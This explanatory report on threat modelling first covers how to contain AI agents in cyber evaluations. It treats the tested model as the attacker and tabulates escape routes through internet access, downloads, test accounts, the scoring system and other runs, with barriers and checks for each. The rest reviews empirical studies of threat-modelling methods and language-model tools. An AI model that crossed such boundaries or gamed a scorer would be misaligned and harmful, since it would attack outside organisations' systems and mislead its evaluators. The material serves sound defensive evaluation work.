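In 2026, AI agents reached real systems outside their tests during cyber evaluations. A test environment therefore needs its own threat model that treats the tested model as the attacker.

Most attackers have to work to gain the ability to run commands on a computer inside the network. An evaluator gives the model that ability at the start, along with hacking tools and a goal that requires breaking into systems, and often tests a version of the model without safeguards. Instructions to stay within the test are not enough to protect real systems, because the model could mistake a real server for part of the exercise and attack it while trying to follow those instructions.

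An evaluator can fill in a table for the test environment much like the one for the clinic.

| Part of the environment | What the model could gain | What should prevent it | Harmless check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to the internet | Access to other organisations' systems | No route out, or a short list of permitted addresses | Try to reach a test server outside the range |
| Software downloads | A way to send data or code out | Tools installed in advance, or a read-only copy of the download site | Try to upload a harmless file |
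| Accounts used to run the test | Control of the evaluator's own systems | Separate accounts with no other permissions | Search the range for passwords and check what each one opens |
| Scoring system | A good score without the attack | Scorer and answers kept outside the range | Compare the score with the log of what happened |
| Other runs | Help from another copy of the model | A fresh environment for each run | Leave a marker in one run and look for it in the next |

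The mistake in Zero Energy's router shows why these checks are necessary. Specialists had spent months designing and reviewing the network, but the models still found a route nobody had intended. That route stayed inside the range, so it only made the result harder to interpret. A similar mistake at the outer boundary could let a model into someone else's network.

Evaluators also can't rely on a boundary just because earlier models failed to cross it. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, but GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed. Evaluators can similarly misjudge how long a sandbox will contain new models. It is safer to assume that a new model may find unknown flaws in the software that contains it, and to put a second, independent barrier behind the first.

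Someone must also be able to stop the test. A range may have no defenders inside it by design, but its outer boundary still needs monitoring. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted almost two days, too long for one person to watch, so the environment should automatically cut the connection when a machine tries to contact an address outside the range.

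## How well threat models find real attacks

Red-team plans and test cases based on a threat model tend to have the same gaps as the model. Researchers usually measure how well a team has identified threats with precision, the share of listed threats that are correct, and recall, the share of existing threats that are listed. If a system has 20 threats and a team lists 10, of which 8 are correct, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.4. Recall is harder to measure because somebody has to know about all 20 threats.

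### Students using STRIDE

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 of their master's students over three years. The students applied STRIDE to a newspaper publisher's digital system. In the first two years, 41 students worked in ten teams on a version with no security controls.

| Measure | Average | Range across teams |
|---|---|---|
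| Correct threats | 21.1 | 8 to 53 |
| Wrong threats | 4.9 | 1 to 15 |
| Missed threats | 38.7 | 2 to 52 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.53 to 0.94 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.13 to 0.96 |

The teams found about 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including write-up time. One team missed only two threats, and without it the average recall would be 0.29. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats. In the third year, 16 students analysed a version that already had login and access controls and got similar results (precision 0.76, recall 0.31).

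The students found the method fairly easy and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that thought the search for threats was harder tended to find more of them, perhaps because they better understood what the task involved.

Two authors decided the right answers. They judged the reports separately and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats. They counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in the STRIDE catalogue the students were using, and as missed if it was in the catalogue and applied to the system but the team gave no example of it. The recall figure therefore measures how completely the students worked through the catalogue. If the catalogue omitted a real attack, missing it would not lower a team's recall, and reporting it would count as an error.

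*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) reports a controlled experiment comparing STRIDE per element, in which analysts consider single components, with STRIDE per interaction, in which they consider pairs of communicating components. The participants, 110 master's students, most of whom knew little about security, analysed a home monitoring system in a four-hour session.

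| Average per team | Per element (14 teams) | Per interaction (13 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 |
| Wrong threats | 14.2 | 15 |
| Missed threats | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Only the difference in recall was statistically significant. One author compiled a separate list of correct answers for each team because the teams had drawn slightly different diagrams.

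The per-interaction version did no better, even though attack paths depend on connections between components. A pair of components is still far from a path, and the version's more complicated instructions may have slowed beginners down. The result suggests that a more elaborate method can find less in the same time, but it is not much evidence against attack-path modelling.

The two studies also show how little one can conclude from a single recall figure. Recall for STRIDE per element was 0.36 in one and 0.62 in the other, but the studies used different systems, different versions of the method and different ways of deciding the right answers.

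### Professionals using attack scenarios

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) made a comparison closer to attack-path modelling in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*. They observed 15 professionals at two automotive organisations. In each organisation, one team used STRIDE to analyse the system diagram element by element. Another analysed the same system with eSTRIDE, a variant that considers assets and risk first and then follows scenarios through the system.

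Teams using either method found threats at the same rate, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones. They also wrote detailed attack scenarios and discussed whether each was feasible. The other teams found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. In the later journal version, Tuma and colleagues report that security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results.

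This supports the earlier suggestion that analysts should start from a few important assets and trace the paths to them. With only four teams, though, the difference could come from the people in them. eSTRIDE also has analysts both follow scenarios and think about risk early, so the study can't separate the benefits of the two.

Scandariato and colleagues describe an experiment with 63 students in which Opdahl and Sindre compared attack trees with misuse cases. In the misuse-case method, analysts brainstorm ways to abuse each function of a system. The students seemed to find more threats with attack trees, but the experimenters did not check whether the threats were correct.

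### A field study in New York

For *The Battle for New York* (2018), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modelling to 25 volunteers at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. The volunteers made up 37% of the command's staff and averaged almost 15 years of experience in information technology and security, but none had used a threat-modelling method at work.

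They learned Center of Gravity, a method from military planning. The analyst identifies the asset on which everything else depends, then asks what it must be able to do, what it needs for that, and how each of those needs could fail. The analyst then works out what could exploit each weakness and writes a defence plan. This resembles tracing a path backwards from an asset, although the analyst doesn't record the attacker's position at each step.

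Each participant had a one-hour class and an individual session of up to an hour on their own job. Together they made 147 proposals. By their own account, 33% were new, 31% improved on existing defences and 36% were already in place. Two senior leaders at Cyber Command judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats they described, but that only 16 had enough detail to carry out immediately.

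Cyber Command adopted measures in eight areas. The researchers had data on three of them for the 120 days after the study.

| Change | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| A second login check on 80 accounts | Stopped attempts to take over five privileged accounts |
| Monitoring software on 1,331 more computers | Detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical |
| A 24-hour trial in which outsiders looked for flaws | Found three unknown vulnerabilities in a public web server |

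The evidence is strongest for the five accounts. The attackers failed at the second check, so they had presumably got past the password and would probably have succeeded without that check. The likely outcome of the 541 attempts is less clear. Cyber Command's lead engineer for the monitoring software thought all of them could have led to a successful attack or an outage, but some might have failed anyway.

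The study shows that staff proposed useful measures, that managers adopted them quickly and that real attackers encountered them. Because it had no control group, it can't show that threat modelling produced these results. Experienced staff might have made the same proposals if given two hours and asked what needed fixing, especially since a second login check is standard advice. Stevens and colleagues reply that Cyber Command had been following official security standards and still hadn't taken these measures. That is a good argument for going beyond compliance, but it doesn't show that doing so requires threat modelling. A comparison group that spent the same two hours listing improvements without a method would have helped settle this.

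The study also can't give a recall figure, because it counts attacks that the new measures met but not those that no participant foresaw.

### Threat models drafted by language models

Researchers have started to measure how well language models do threat modelling. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared ThreMoLIA, a tool they built on GPT-5, with Microsoft's older Threat Modeling Tool, which doesn't use a language model. They gave both tools diagrams and descriptions of two applications deliberately built with vulnerabilities for training. An expert then checked how many of the known vulnerabilities each tool's threats covered.

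| Application | ThreMoLIA | Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat, a cloud service | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| VulnBank, a bank, from the basic input | 46 of 63 | 35 of 63 |
| VulnBank, best combination of outputs with extra documents | 58 of 63 | Not applicable |

In Adamov and colleagues' headline comparison, ThreMoLIA covered 65 of 70 vulnerabilities and Microsoft's tool covered 39, but the first figure is for ThreMoLIA's best combination and the second is for a single run. With only the basic input, ThreMoLIA covered 53. Some of its advantage comes from the ten vulnerabilities in VulnBank's AI customer-support feature, all of which Microsoft's tool missed. ThreMoLIA's best combination covered 48 of VulnBank's other 53 vulnerabilities, and Microsoft's tool covered 35.

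ThreMoLIA therefore seems to miss fewer threats, but the study doesn't measure how many wrong or irrelevant ones it lists. Adamov and colleagues argue that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching vulnerability. This is reasonable, but it means a tool could get a perfect score by listing every conceivable threat to every component, which would leave users with a long list to review.

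An attack graph is harder to draft than a list of threats because its steps have to fit together. In *GARAGE*, Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026) had eight language models draft attack graphs for four cars that researchers had already hacked, including a Jeep Cherokee and a BMW i3. The models could search a collection of vulnerabilities and car-security reports. Pi and colleagues removed the reports on the car in question and withheld its make and model, so that the models would have to reason from its design. They made 320 runs and, to limit fabrication, required the graphs to agree with the search results.

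Pi and colleagues score each path in two ways. The first score credits every correct step, while the second credits only the steps before the first one that wouldn't work, because an attacker couldn't get any further. Under the second score, a five-step path whose third step is wrong earns at most 24 of the 60 points for completeness, even if the other four steps are right. Models that anyone can download often did well on the first score and badly on the second, which suggests they could identify individual techniques but couldn't join them into a working attack. Pi and colleagues conclude that language models can draft the broad tactics of an attack but need human experts for the details.

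Results are better in studies that measure agreement with experts, but partly because the tasks are easier. *SynAT* (2026) describes software that turns online discussions of attacks into attack trees. Analysts at Huawei accepted 102 of 121 trees, rejecting 13 because the company's database already covered the attack and 6 because they were hard to understand. The software only had to summarise attacks that people had already described, so the result is weak evidence that it could find a new path through an unfamiliar system. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) compares language models' attack graphs of security exercises with those drawn by human experts. The models' graphs captured most of the important information but had faults such as invented numbering.

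Other researchers use language models as judges, which is cheap but risky. In *ThreatForest* (2026), a panel of models scored model-written attack trees, and a judge from a different model family agreed with the panel to within one level on 97.6% of the graded judgements. The paper acknowledges that a model judging another model's output may miss the same problems the other model missed. The paper also says its system can invent threats, but does not measure how often this happens.

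In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested 52 configurations of eight language models on sorting threats to 5G networks into STRIDE's categories. Models adapted to telecommunications or security were not consistently better than general ones, and some answers were not valid classifications.

None of these studies tests whether people do better with such a tool than without it, which is probably what a security team would care about most. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024) describes a plan to test this by having participants judge whether threats are real, with or without a diagram and with or without help from a language model. The researchers had run a pilot with 41 students and planned to continue with practitioners. Until someone completes a study like this,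 a team can't assume that a tool with high recall will improve its own threat model, because staff might accept threats the tool made up or stop looking once they have a long list.

### Who decides what the right answer is?

Each way of deciding the right answers leaves something out.

| Source of the right answers | Where researchers used it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A catalogue of threats | Scandariato and colleagues | Attacks that aren't in the catalogue |
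| An expert's own analysis | Tuma and Scandariato | Attacks that the expert overlooked |
| Deliberate vulnerabilities | Adamov and colleagues | Flaws that nobody planted |
| A published attack | Pi and colleagues | Other attacks on the same system |
| Later attacks on the organisation | Stevens and colleagues | Attacks that nobody tried or noticed |

Applications with deliberate vulnerabilities are probably best for comparing tools, since everyone can use the same ones and the flaws certainly exist. But the flaws are usually separate, so a tool could find them all without seeing how an attacker would combine them. In the clinic example, a better test would give credit for finding the whole path that the three weaknesses form from the contact form to the patient records.

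Attacks that happen after a team finishes a threat model are the most realistic test of its predictions. MITRE's four OpenClaw cases don't provide this test because they all happened before the project published its threat model in February.

A team without a complete list of the real threats can roughly estimate how many it has missed by having two groups analyse the system separately. Suppose one group finds 20 correct threats, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second group has found half of the first group's threats. If it also found half of all the threats, there are about 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 in total, of which the two groups together have found 25. The true number is likely to be higher, because both groups tend to find the obvious threats and miss the obscure ones.

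### Do attack paths lead to better tests?

The studies above compare ways of finding threats on paper. None compares red-team exercises planned from attack paths with exercises planned without them. Sinha and colleagues recommend structured threat modelling for AI red teams, but they base this on the experience of conventional security teams, not on an experiment. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) cites cases in which researchers used a threat model to plan successful attacks on applications that contain language models, but the same researchers might have succeeded without the threat model.

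AI testers would make a comparison easier, since researchers can run them many times. *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (2025) is about guiding a language model with attack trees. But a model that loses track of a long task may need an attack tree more than an experienced person does, so results for AI testers may not apply to human ones.

A convincing experiment with people would use several copies of a realistic system with known attack paths. Analysts who don't know those paths would write a threat model. All the red teams would receive the same diagrams and documents, but only some would also receive the model's paths, so that any difference in results wouldn't simply come from knowing the system better. If the threat model took 40 hours, the teams without it should get 40 more hours for testing, so that both groups have the same total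 time.

The researchers would then count the working attack paths each team found, and judges who didn't know which teams had guidance would rate how serious each path was. Paths that the threat model had left out would be especially important. If guided teams found more of the paths in the model than unguided teams did, but fewer of the others, the guidance would have narrowed their search.

The main obstacle is the number of teams needed. If 40% of unguided teams and 60% of guided teams would reach the flag, the researchers would need about 97 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They could use far fewer by having each team test two systems, one with guidance and one without, and comparing the share of paths it found in each. If guidance raised that share by 20 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of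 30 points between teams, about 20 teams would be enough. Half of them should start with the guided system, because a team that has learned to think in paths may continue to do so without guidance.

### Do threat models only record what people already believed?

A possible objection to threat models is that they only record what the modellers already believe. If the modellers think nobody can reach a laptop, their diagram will show no attack path through it. The usual reply is that a fixed list of tactics makes them consider questions they would not have thought to ask.

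Some evidence supports the reply. In New York, 12 of the 25 participants said the method had shown them needs, capabilities or weaknesses they had never considered. In the third year of Scandariato and colleagues' study, the teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Before, all four teams neglected authentication, although their instructions mentioned it, and assumed the system would know who its users were. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, session time limits and monitoring of login attempts, and they often considered how customers could tell the real system from a fake.

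Neither result is conclusive. The New York figure is self-reported, and the other 13 participants reported nothing new. The students might have improved simply because they were looking at the system a second time. Both studies also used fixed questions other than the tactics in ATT&CK or ATLAS.

Evidence also suggests that lists have limits. Most of the student teams missed more than half of the applicable threats even with the catalogue, so having a list of questions doesn't ensure that people answer them well. A list also can't prompt questions it doesn't contain. Microsoft's tool missed every vulnerability in VulnBank's AI feature, while ThreMoLIA, which draws on ATLAS and other lists of threats to AI, found them all. The lists and the language model may each explain part of the difference.

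The objection is strongest when analysts don't write down their assumptions. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, note that analysts usually leave them implicit. Most of the teams in Tuma and Scandariato's experiment also recorded few or none. A list of tactics won't reveal a false assumption if the analyst uses that assumption to rule out a tactic, as when the analyst in the earlier example skipped Credential Access, assuming that the clinic's laptop held no patient records.

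With little effort, a team can test on its own system whether a catalogue of attack tactics helps analysts find real attacks or only records what they already believed. Each analyst first lists every attack they can think of without the catalogue. One group then goes through the catalogue's tactics and marks any attacks they add, while another spends the same extra time thinking without it, to show how much a second look adds on its own. The catalogue helps if the group using it adds more attacks that work when testers try them.
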